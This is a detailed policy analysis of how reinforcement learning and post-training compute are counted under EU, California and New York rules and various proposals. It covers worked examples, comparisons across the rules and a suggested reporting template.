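The figures for Composer 1.5 and Beam show that post-training can use as much compute as pre-training in an individual model, by some measures, but they don't test the prediction about the largest runs. Post-training's share was much lower for Olmo 3, so this isn't true of every model.

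The evidence on OpenAI's later models comes from outside the company. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base, so 18 months of improvement came from reinforcement learning and other post-training. If this is right, a total of OpenAI's training compute should include GPT-4o's pre-training only once.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* infers that OpenAI relied on post-training to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks with less total compute. The main reason it gives for OpenAI not post-training GPT-4.5 in the same way is that scaling up post-training takes a lot of testing and high-quality data, and market pressure left OpenAI little time. Compute totals for finished models usually exclude this testing.

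### Experiments and failed runs

Final training runs used only 18% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours that went into Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues attribute the other 82% to development, which includes failed runs, tests of different settings and experiments with data. Development took about half of the compute for an earlier family of models, whose training was mostly pre-training. They argue that development's share grew because each added stage of training needs its own experiments.

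Reinforcement learning needed far more experimentation than pre-training:

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 503,049 | 35,605 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, sampling | 909,581 | 79,537 | 91.3% |

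The final reinforcement learning runs took about 115,000 GPU-hours, while all the reinforcement learning took 1.41 million, or 12 times as many. Reinforcement learning made up 8% of the hours in final runs and 17% of the hours overall. A report limited to final runs would therefore understate both the total hours and the share spent on reinforcement learning.

The 8.34 million hours exclude the generation of synthetic training data, which took another 4.9 million hours on a less powerful type of chip. Morrison and colleagues calculate emissions from energy use at the same rate throughout, so emissions can be compared across the two types of chip even though hours can't. With data generation included, final runs account for about 16% of the emissions from running the chips.

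Denain and Wu found similar proportions in the spending of commercial developers. They compared each company's total spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
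| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Because companies pay for research months before a release, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later. They estimated the cost of the final runs from operation counts, assumed utilisation and rental prices.

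MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, which is probably too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers rented computing but not the company's own hardware, so its true share could be lower than 12.3%.

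The Olmo 3 figure of 18% is within the range of these three companies' figures, though it comes from measured GPU-hours rather than dollars. None of the companies separates pre-training from post-training in its figure, so only Olmo 3 shows how much of the experimentation was for reinforcement learning.

Which runs count as final and which as experiments is also partly a choice. In the Olmo 3 fine-tuning stage, the developers ran four learning rates side by side and merged the results of two. Morrison and colleagues list those two as final runs and presumably count the other two as development. In *Olmo 3*, the developers instead count all the time on their 1,024-chip cluster from the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter Think model. Those 56 days come to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The total includes all four fine-tuning runs, repeated evaluations and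 time lost to crashes, but not the 21 days of further reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1 Think, which would add about $226,000 at the same price.

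## Which computation the existing rules count

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI developers have special duties. In the EU, a model normally qualifies as a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider, usually the company that develops and releases it, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations.

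When a model is trained with heavy reinforcement learning, the definition of training compute can determine whether it crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and then does reinforcement learning a thousand times the size of the example run. Counting sampling, updates and a reference model brings the total to 9.6×10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's higher threshold. Adding the 32-billion-parameter judge brings it to 1.09×10^25 FLOP, just over that threshold.

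A fuller version of the example run makes the rules easier to compare. Sampling takes 3.2×10^20 FLOP, updates 9.6×10^20, and the reference model another 3.2×10^20. The judge reads every rollout once, which takes 1.28×10^21. Before the run, the developer fine-tuned the judge on 2.6 billion tokens, which took 5×10^20. The developer also abandoned an earlier attempt at the whole run after 10^21. The total is 4.38×10^21 FLOP.

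### What the EU guidelines include

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to count compute, mainly in paragraphs 118 to 125. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

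For the 10^25 threshold, a developer has to estimate cumulative compute, which generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This rule builds on a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act that gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but its rule on synthetic data applies to sampling rollouts unless the developer publishes them. If a model trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, the developer must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded data. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100. The rule makes a big difference for training runs like that of Gill and colleagues' customer service agent, where sampling took about 89% of the operations.

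The annex also lists computation that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- research that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions
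- recomputing activations to save memory

The last exclusion probably doesn't cover recomputing the old probabilities in GRPO or PPO, because saving memory isn't the purpose of that pass.

### Running a judge or a reference model

The list excludes training a reward model but doesn't mention running one, so the general rule applies. A judge's scores determine which rollouts become more likely, so running the judge contributes to the policy's capabilities and should count. The exclusion for evaluation covers only purely diagnostic processes, so it doesn't cover judging that changes the weights, even if a developer argues that judging is a kind of evaluation.

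The same reasoning applies to the reference model, whose output enters the calculation of each update. On this reading, the example run's cumulative compute is 2.88×10^21 FLOP, covering sampling, updates, the reference model and running the judge. This total excludes the judge's training. It also excludes the abandoned run if the developer used none of its weights or data in the final model.

Because of the EU rules' exclusion for value functions, two developers who performed the same amount of arithmetic could have different totals. PPO's critic is a value function, so if the example run used PPO with a critic as large as the policy, the developer could leave out 9.6×10^20 FLOP of critic training. GRPO has no critic but often needs extra rollouts, which would all count.

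Providers may estimate compute from either the hardware or the architecture, and they count operations equally in every number format. The estimate must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30%, and the provider must document its assumptions. In the example run, leaving out sampling would lower the total by 11%, which is within the margin, but leaving out the judge would lower it by 44%, which exceeds the margin. The margin is also meant for difficulties in estimating, such as having to forecast compute before training ends, and not for choosing a narrower definition of what counts.

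The annex allows developers of some large dense language models to approximate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which could put their estimates well outside that margin. For the example run, this formula gives 9.6×10^20 FLOP, which is only the update compute and a third of the cumulative total.

### The narrower definition for smaller models

For models without systemic risk, training compute means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Developers compare this figure with the 10^23 threshold.

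It is unclear whether sampling contributes directly to updates. In its broader definition, the Commission treats synthetic data separately from direct contributions to updates, which suggests that generating data is an indirect contribution. If so, the narrower count for the example run is 9.6×10^20 FLOP. But in a study for the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues, who were part of a group of experts that advised on the guidelines, use nearly the same phrase and include reinforcement learning rollouts in it. On their interpretation, the count is 2.88×10^21 FLOP, three times as high.

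The definition won't affect whether most models cross the 10^23 FLOP threshold, because their pre-training alone exceeds it. Pre-training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2×10^23 FLOP, 250 times as much as the example run uses under the broader count. The definition matters more to companies that modify other developers' models.

Many robot policies fall outside the 10^23 test however much compute they use, because they output movements rather than language, images or video. The Commission similarly says that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or video games is not a general-purpose model if it can do little else. A vision-language model that controls a robot by writing tool calls generates text, so it could meet the test, but it would still be exempt if it could perform only a narrow range of tasks.

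### Changes up to 2026

The 10^23 threshold was 10^22 in the draft guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission explains that it raised the figure after removing non-commercial groups' research models from its reference examples, because it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the law should cover.

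The final guidelines do not appear to have changed since. The Commission's page for them, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no revised version in May 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown at the end of July, still gives 10^23 as the indicative threshold. It dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission dates them to 18 July 2025, so this looks like a mistake rather than evidence of a new version. It also summarises the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, and none of the changes it describes concerns training compute.

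*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but that by April it had made no commitment to do so. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, because the current figure would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A tenfold increase would affect far more models than settling most of the disagreements about which compute to count.

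Developers may be able to settle some unclear cases with the regulator. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The office expects to use its formal powers when those discussions don't achieve enough.

### The two-question test

Erben and colleagues propose a test that developers could apply to any new training technique:

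1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state?

Computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. Updates count under the first question, and rollouts count under the second because they come from the current policy and would be much less useful for training a different model. Erben and colleagues also count AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

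For a frozen teacher or preference model, they count running the model but not training it. If two models learn from each other, training and running both models count. Their example is a generative adversarial network, in which one model makes fake data and the other tries to detect it. A PPO critic seems to fit this case too, since the critic learns from the policy's rollouts and the policy learns from the critic's predictions. A developer applying this test would therefore count the critic's training, which the Commission's guidelines exclude.

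The test also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data that could be reused to train other models. Erben and colleagues compare such data to an ordinary dataset, which anyone can store and use again. They acknowledge that this exclusion is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, because one of its recitals names synthetic data generation as part of cumulative compute.

They illustrate the distinction with Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To prepare for preference tuning, its developers collected answers from the model itself and from a pool of other models, and had a model such as GPT-4o rate them. They then formed pairs of better and worse answers and trained Tülu on the pairs, using a frozen reference copy for comparison. Erben and colleagues exclude the answers and the ratings, which other developers could use. They include the training passes and the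 reference model's passes over the pairs:

8 × (405×10^9 parameters) × (150×10^6 tokens) ≈ 5×10^20 FLOP

The tuning used roughly a hundred-thousandth as much compute as the original model's training, which took 4×10^25 FLOP. It raised the model's average evaluation score from 58.2 to 61.2.

The Tülu case is hard to reconcile with the rule that running a frozen preference model counts. In both preference tuning and reinforcement learning, a policy writes answers and another model rates them. The Tülu answers existed before the tuning began, whereas GRPO needs new ones at every step. If the developer of the example run had sampled and judged all 4 million rollouts in advance and then trained on stored preferences, Erben and colleagues would exclude the sampling and the judging. The count would fall from 2.88×10^21 to 1.28×10^21 FLOP, even if the chips performed the same number of operations.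 The Commission would count the sampling either way, because the rollouts aren't public.

Many systems fall between these cases. A developer might generate a large batch of rollouts, train on it for a while and then generate the next batch with the updated policy. Each batch is sampled from the current model, but the developer could also save it and use it to train another model later. The two questions don't establish how quickly data must lose its value to count.

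### How much a developer can ignore

Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total training compute. They chose this figure because estimates from hardware and from parameters still differ by about 20% after averaging. Developers would certify that the untracked operations stay below the limit. The regulator could still ask for a full count of any technique that raised concerns about risk.

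The total includes pre-training, so this exemption could cover all of a model's reinforcement learning. The example run adds 0.4% to the compute of an 8-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. For Reflection's Beam, whether the exemption applies would depend on the length of the rollouts. If they averaged 20,000 tokens, sampling and updates would be about 10% of the combined total, and Reflection could leave them untracked. If they averaged 100,000 tokens, that share would be 36%.

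An exemption of this size makes sense for a threshold that separates models by factors of ten. Its weakness is that post-training can improve important abilities with very little compute, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

### Industry principles and counting everything

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, published a shorter set of principles in May 2024. Its *Issue Brief* recommends counting operations equally in all number formats and leaving out recomputation and discarded versions of a model. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. When several versions of one base model exceed a threshold, it proposes that developers report only the best version in each period of, for example, six months.

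The Forum's brief doesn't mention sampling, reward models or synthetic data. Under one of its principles, separately trained models count as one model only if a developer has trained them together at least partly. Otherwise, the compute of each is reported separately. The example run's judge and policy never train together, so a developer could reasonably assign all of the judge's compute to the judge. The policy's total would then be 1.6×10^21 FLOP, covering sampling, updates and the reference model. A developer who counted only updates as training would report 9.6×10^20 FLOP, and the brief doesn't clearly rule this out.

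Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the Forum's rules would let developers hide large parts of their work. They want developers to count all the compute used to create a model, including dataset preparation, teacher models and abandoned branches. They reason that a company will move work into any category that regulators exempt.

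They would allow two exemptions. First, developers wouldn't have to count the compute behind open models and datasets that they obtained free from others, since anyone can use these and their history is often unknown. To prevent a company from releasing a half-finished model just to reset its count, regulators could still include anything the company itself had released in the previous six months. Second, developers wouldn't have to count compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.

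Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions for safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. In reinforcement learning, for example, a single run may reward a policy both for solving problems and for refusing harmful requests, and the same update can affect both behaviors. Casper and colleagues accept that the line is blurred and would require an auditable justification for each exemption, which would probably rule out exemptions for most mixed runs.

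The treatment of abandoned runs makes a larger difference. Erben and colleagues exclude them because they see failed experiments as contributing to general knowledge rather than to one model. The Commission excludes them for similar reasons. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the rejected versions helped produce the final one. This argument is convincing when the runs are direct alternatives, but less so when they are exploratory research that informs many later models.

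The example run's abandoned attempt is small compared with those in real projects. All the reinforcement learning done while developing Olmo 3 took 12 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs. A rule that counted such work could therefore make a developer's reinforcement learning total several times larger.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer.

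This wording prevents a developer from stopping the count at the end of pre-training, but it doesn't specify which operations belong to reinforcement learning. Sampling is an essential part of the method, so a developer could hardly leave it out. Running a judge during the run probably counts for the same reason. Training the judge happens before the run, and an abandoned run didn't train the model in question, so both are more likely to fall outside the definition.

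New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined the threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million. It separately covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Without this provision, developers could easily use distillation to stay below the threshold, since training the smaller model can take relatively few operations. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

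### The example run under each rule

In the table, a question mark means that the text is silent or unclear and the answer is an interpretation.

| Computation | FLOP | EU, for 10^25 | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3.2×10^20 | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? |
| Updates | 9.6×10^20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
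| Running the reference model | 3.2×10^20 | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? |
| Running the judge | 1.28×10^21 | Yes? | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes? |
| Training the judge | 5×10^20 | No | No | No? | Yes | No? |
| Abandoned run | 1×10^21 | No | No | No | Yes | No? |
| Total | 4.38×10^21 | 2.88×10^21 | 2.88×10^21 | 1.6×10^21 | 4.38×10^21 | 2.88×10^21 |

The totals range from 1.6×10^21 to 4.38×10^21 FLOP, a factor of 2.7. The EU total agrees with that of Erben and colleagues, but this depends on how one interprets the gaps in the guidelines. If the Commission decided that running a judge doesn't count, the EU total would also be 1.6×10^21.

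Most of the uncertainty here comes from the judge. If a simple program did the scoring and no run had been abandoned, every column would show 1.6×10^21. Rules that seem to agree on ordinary runs can therefore give very different totals as developers start using larger judges.

### Tracing synthetic data

Developers who are asked to count synthetic data can object that its compute is often impossible to trace. Erben and colleagues point out that you can't tell from a text which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. They add that there is no standard amount of compute per example, because a developer may have generated ten candidates or a hundred to get one good example. They mention UltraFeedback, a preference dataset made with 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute is unknown.

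The Commission's rules address part of this objection. They exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, partly because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. For private synthetic data, developers count everything generated, including examples later filtered out, so they can calculate the total from the number of tokens generated and the size of the model without working out the compute behind each example they kept.

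For data bought from another company, Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates based on what the developer knows and on the market price of compute. The size of the seller's model is often secret, as with judges used through an API, so these estimates could be off by far more than the Commission's 30% margin. Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, since a buyer always knows what it paid.

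The objection is much weaker for reinforcement learning, because the policy normally generates its rollouts during the run on chips the developer owns or rents, and the training program can log every token. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports compute as an imperfect measure of capability for now and calls it more "readily trackable" than data. It notes that developers already have to record training compute for other purposes, such as calculating energy use.

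The exemption for public data is a harder problem because it depends on whether the data is published, not on the computation used to generate it. A developer who generates a dataset and makes it publicly accessible could leave out that compute, while a competitor who keeps an identical dataset private has to include it. Erben and colleagues raise a related concern about treating developers differently depending on whether they generate or acquire their data.

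### Distillation

Under the EU rules, developers must count the compute used to generate private data with a teacher model, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a 32-billion-parameter teacher, pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, generates 2×10^10 tokens to train a smaller model. The developer must count the 1.28×10^21 FLOP used to generate the tokens, but not the 5.8×10^24 FLOP used to pre-train the teacher, which is about 4,500 times as much.

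Casper and colleagues would include both if the developer had also trained the teacher model. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost left out the R1 models it was distilled from. The Commission's rules would allow the same omission.

Including the teacher's compute better reflects the resources needed to produce the smaller model from scratch. But, as with shared scorers, the same compute would then appear in several models' totals, and some of those models may gain very little from the teacher. Erben and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to convert an improvement gained from another model into an amount of compute. The RAISE Act's original wording avoided the need for this conversion by covering distilled models directly.

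### Modifying another company's model

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model can become a provider with duties of its own. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. It made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would be harder on those who modify large models.

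The draft guidelines had used a fixed limit, which the law firm Pinsent Masons gives as a third of 10^22 FLOP, or 3.3×10^21. The example run would have been just below this limit at 2.88×10^21 FLOP and above it with everything included. Under the final rule, the limit for the 8-billion-parameter model is a third of its 7.2×10^23 FLOP of pre-training, or 2.4×10^23 FLOP, which equals about 83 example runs.

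If the company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit is fixed at 3.3×10^24 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP for any other. For a model that exceeded the relevant compute threshold, the fixed limit is lower than a third of its actual compute. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make the rule stricter for companies that build on its model.

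The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances. That is fair for ordinary fine-tuning, which usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for pre-training. It may even be true of DeepSeek-R1. On the high estimate that Erben and colleagues use, post-training took 20% of R1's total compute. That is a quarter of the compute used for the rest of its training, still below the one-third threshold.

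Reinforcement learning could make the rule apply more often, as more recent models show. Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2.5 took about 5.7 times as much compute as the base model, which is 17 times the limit if Cursor's percentages refer to operations. Beam's developer trained its own base model, so the rule doesn't apply. But if another company had done the reinforcement learning, sampling and updates together would have exceeded the limit of a third of the pre-training compute once rollouts averaged about 60,000 tokens. If only updates counted, the average would have had to reach about 80,000 tokens.

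The choice between the Commission's two definitions therefore matters. For a model without systemic risk, the company counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. If sampling and scoring don't qualify, almost none of the compute in some runs would count. In the experiment by Labiad and colleagues, where a larger model tested the policy's ideas, updates took less than 1% of the operations. A company could use several times the original model's compute on runs like this and remain below the limit.

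A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training data summary have to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model does too, so the company must also notify the Commission and do its own risk assessment and security work.

Reinforcement learning could also move a model into the systemic-risk category for the first time. The guidelines require developers who start from existing weights to count the compute used to produce those weights. If Kimi K2.5 took 5×10^24 FLOP to train, as in the earlier illustration, it would be below the systemic-risk threshold on its own. Cursor's 2.8×10^25 FLOP of further training would bring the total to 3.3×10^25, more than three times the threshold.

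## What a reporting standard could ask for

The rules on training compute differ on what to count, and no single definition suits everyone who uses the figures. A report can list the quantities behind the total, such as tokens and model sizes, so that readers can apply their own definitions. Existing proposals and forms cover some of these quantities, but none covers all the ones that reinforcement learning adds.

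### Existing proposals and forms

Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers publish five figures: total FLOP, the FLOP used for sampling, updates and scoring, and the update share, ρ. The example run with a 32-billion-parameter judge used 3.2×10^20 FLOP for sampling, 9.6×10^20 for updates and 1.28×10^21 for scoring, which gives a total of 2.56×10^21 and a ρ of 0.375. The total and ρ can always be calculated from the other three figures.

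None of the five figures obviously covers the compute used by a reference model. Adding one to this run takes another 3.2×10^20 FLOP. ρ then becomes 0.33 if the developer lists the reference model's pass separately, or 0.44 if the developer counts it under updates. Wilhelm and Kao logged the tokens in all their runs but left token counts out of their recommendation.

Casper and colleagues want an itemised report that auditors can check, in which the developer justifies every estimate and exemption. They compare it to financial accounting, where companies often have to estimate the "fair value" of an asset. They don't specify the items, but suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish templates and acceptable error margins.

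Erben and colleagues propose that developers record the cluster used in each phase of training, the utilisation, the training time, the architecture and parameter counts, and the method and assumptions behind the compute estimate. A developer who notifies the regulator before training would also supply the number format, the expected rate of hardware failures, and the shortest and longest planned duration. Because the list is organised by phase, a developer could report one cluster and one utilisation figure for all of its reinforcement learning without mentioning the scorer.

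The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computation and time used in training, along with known or estimated energy use. The Model Documentation Form in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes fields for the amount of training computation and how the provider measured it, but it doesn't divide the amount among sampling, scoring and updates.

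Academic authors fill in a different form, the checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It covers the type of hardware, the running time, the compute for each experiment and for all of them together, and whether the project needed more compute than the paper reports, such as for failed experiments. Few other forms cover failed experiments. But authors can complete the checklist without separating the stages, and they may overlook a judge used through an API because it doesn't run on their hardware. In "Please report your compute", a 2023 appeal in *Communications of the ACM*, Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu urged researchers to publish training compute, but a researcher could do so and still publish only a total.

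| Proposal or form | Main compute fields | What it lacks for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and Kao | FLOP in total and by stage, ρ | Tokens, model sizes, GPU-hours, exclusions |
| Casper and colleagues | Itemised compute and cost, with reasons for estimates and exemptions | A fixed list of items |
| Erben and colleagues | Cluster and utilisation by phase, duration, architecture, method | Tokens sampled, scorer, outside models |
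| EU Model Documentation Form | Total computation, method, training time, energy | Any division by stage |
| NeurIPS checklist | Hardware, running time, compute per experiment and overall | Any division by stage, outside models |
| "Please report your compute" | Training compute | Any division by stage |

### A template for the example run

The table below combines these proposals and adds the missing items. It uses the fuller version of the example run, with a reference model and a 32-billion-parameter judge that reads each rollout once. The GPU-hours are estimates for chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 5% utilisation during sampling and 30% elsewhere.

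| Stage | Active parameters | Tokens | Passes per token | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 8 billion | 20 billion | 1 forward | 3.2×10^20 | 1,778 |
| Scoring by the judge | 32 billion | 20 billion | 1 forward | 1.28×10^21 | 1,185 |
| Reference model | 8 billion | 20 billion | 1 forward | 3.2×10^20 | 296 |
| Updates | 8 billion, all trained | 20 billion | 1 forward, 1 backward | 9.6×10^20 | 889 |
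| Total | | | | 2.88×10^21 | 4,148 |

The reference model has its own row so that readers can decide where it belongs. A second, shorter table covers what doesn't fit into rows by stage:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recipe | GRPO, 1,000 steps, 250 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt |
| Token counts | Prompts included; no tokens discarded, replayed or read from a cache |
| Number format | 16-bit in every stage |
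| Outside models | None |
| Left out: training the judge | 2.6 billion tokens, 5×10^20 FLOP |
| Left out: abandoned attempt | 1×10^21 FLOP |
| Left out: pre-training | Policy and judge |
| Error margin | FLOP up to about 9% too low, because the formulas omit attention |

The recipe is included because the number of rollouts per problem can affect the result even when the total and ρ stay the same. If the developer had used a judge through an API, the row for outside models would list the judge's name and version, its input and output token counts, and the price paid.

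A log for an agent should count separately the tokens the policy wrote, the tokens it read for the first time and the tokens it reused from a cache. Without separate counts, nobody outside the project can tell how much sampling compute the customer service agent trained by Gill and colleagues used.

A developer can fill in most of the template only after the run. Erben and colleagues want developers to give notice in the last days or weeks before pre-training, when they don't yet know how long the rollouts will become. If rollouts in the example run grew from 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, every FLOP figure would rise by 60%, twice the error the EU allows. A forecast for reinforcement learning should therefore give a range and the assumed rollout length, and the developer should replace it with logged figures after the run.

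### Extra lines for robot models

Wilhelm and Kao present their work as useful for robot learning, but all their experiments are on mathematics problems, and their five figures would omit most of the resources used in a real robot run. For example, an operator might record 40 demonstrations before the invented robot policy makes its 200 one-minute practice attempts, then take control 60 times during practice.

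| Extra line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action chunks generated | 8,000, with all 50 actions in each carried out |
| Frozen backbone | Run again during updates, results not saved |
| Simulator time | None |
| Robot time | 3.3 hours of practice, 40 minutes of demonstrations |
| Human control during practice | 60 interventions, 25 minutes in total |
| Resets by hand | 200 |

The report needs to state whether the backbone's results are saved, because saving them would cut update compute from 3.9×10^16 to 7×10^14 FLOP. It also needs to give both the number and length of human interventions, since 60 brief corrections take much less work than 60 complete takeovers. A developer who trains in simulation would report the simulator's GPU-hours and CPU-hours separately from the policy's, and would list any world model as a separate network with its own parameter and token counts.

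### Recalculating a total from token counts

A reader who has the parameters, tokens and passes can calculate the total under any definition in use. Counting only updates gives 6 × 8 billion parameters × 20 billion tokens = 9.6×10^20 FLOP. Adding the judge's training and the abandoned attempt to the table's total gives 4.38×10^21 FLOP for all the project's computation.

Token counts also help when researchers disagree about the formula. If the developer trained only a small adapter, the formulas in use would give anywhere from 6.4×10^20 to 9.6×10^20 FLOP for the same updates. A reader who has only the FLOP figure can't convert it to another convention without knowing which formula the developer used. If the report also gives the number of tokens and trained parameters, the reader can calculate the compute directly with either formula.

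The same applies to compute that can be calculated only later. If a run uses an API model as a judge and the company reveals the model's size two years afterward, anyone with the judge's token counts can then calculate the scoring compute.

### Three levels of access

Publishing the complete template would reveal a lot about a commercial model. Anyone who knows the sampling FLOP and the tokens sampled can divide one by the other and find the size of the policy:

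3.2×10^20 / (2 × 2×10^10) = 8 billion active parameters

GPU-hours and FLOP together also reveal utilisation, and so how good the developer's engineering is. A developer who wants to keep such details secret could publish the FLOP for each stage and give the token counts and GPU-hours only to a regulator.

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) discusses a similar division between public disclosure and disclosure to trusted actors. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they manage the risks of their frontier models, except where this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They also promised to share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield lists expected training compute among the items that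 companies could share, either publicly or only with those trusted actors.

| Access | Contents | What a reader could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Short public table | FLOP by stage, exclusions, error margin | A missing stage, such as a judge |
| Itemised report to a regulator | Also tokens, parameters, chips, GPU-hours, outside suppliers | Figures that don't fit together |
| Logs open to auditors | Also token logs for each step and the cluster's job records | False entries and unreported runs |

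A recent case shows that outsiders can get deep access to a leading developer, but that little of what they see may reach the public. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say whether they depended on redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

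An auditor of compute figures could work the same way, confirming that a public total agreed with the logs while keeping the logs secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a similar plan. The company intends to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, to monitor its published measures, including how it allocates compute.

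### Objections to disclosure

Companies may object that competitors could use compute figures to estimate a company's costs and the likely capabilities of its models. Belfield accepts that the concern is real and argues for weighing it against the public benefit in each case. Giving the information to a government or the public, rather than privately to selected competitors, should also avoid problems with competition law. The three levels of access answer much of the companies' objection, but competitors could still see from the public table roughly how much a company relies on reinforcement learning, which may be the most sensitive figure for some companies.

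Another objection is that reporting takes too much work. Belfield replies that a frontier developer already holds this information and that documenting it would take a small fraction of the cost and time of a training run. This is convincing for tokens and GPU-hours, which training software and cluster operators record anyway, but less so for the judge's tokens or cached tokens, which a developer may be unable to reconstruct if nobody logged them during the run. A university group with one small experiment could reasonably publish only the table by stage. Erben and colleagues likewise want the amount of documentation to depend on the risk and what a regulator needs to verify.

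A developer could also reduce its reported compute by paying another company to do the work. Casper and colleagues would count whatever a developer buys, and they treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. But the buyer may not know how much compute the supplier used. The template partly solves this by asking for tokens and prices, which the buyer knows. The supplier could then give the regulator its FLOP per token in confidence, without revealing it to the buyer.

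People may start to manipulate a figure once it has consequences. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." If reviewers came to regard a high ρ as a sign of efficient training, a developer could raise it from 0.75 to 0.86 in the rule-scored example run by training twice on every rollout. The evidence doesn't support any ideal value of ρ, so a standard should have developers report the division without rewarding a particular one. Developers should also report the size of each excluded item, so that moving work into an exempt category would lower the official total but leave the work visible in the report.

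The last difficulty is technical. In asynchronous training, sampling and updates overlap, so dividing the elapsed time between them is fairly arbitrary.

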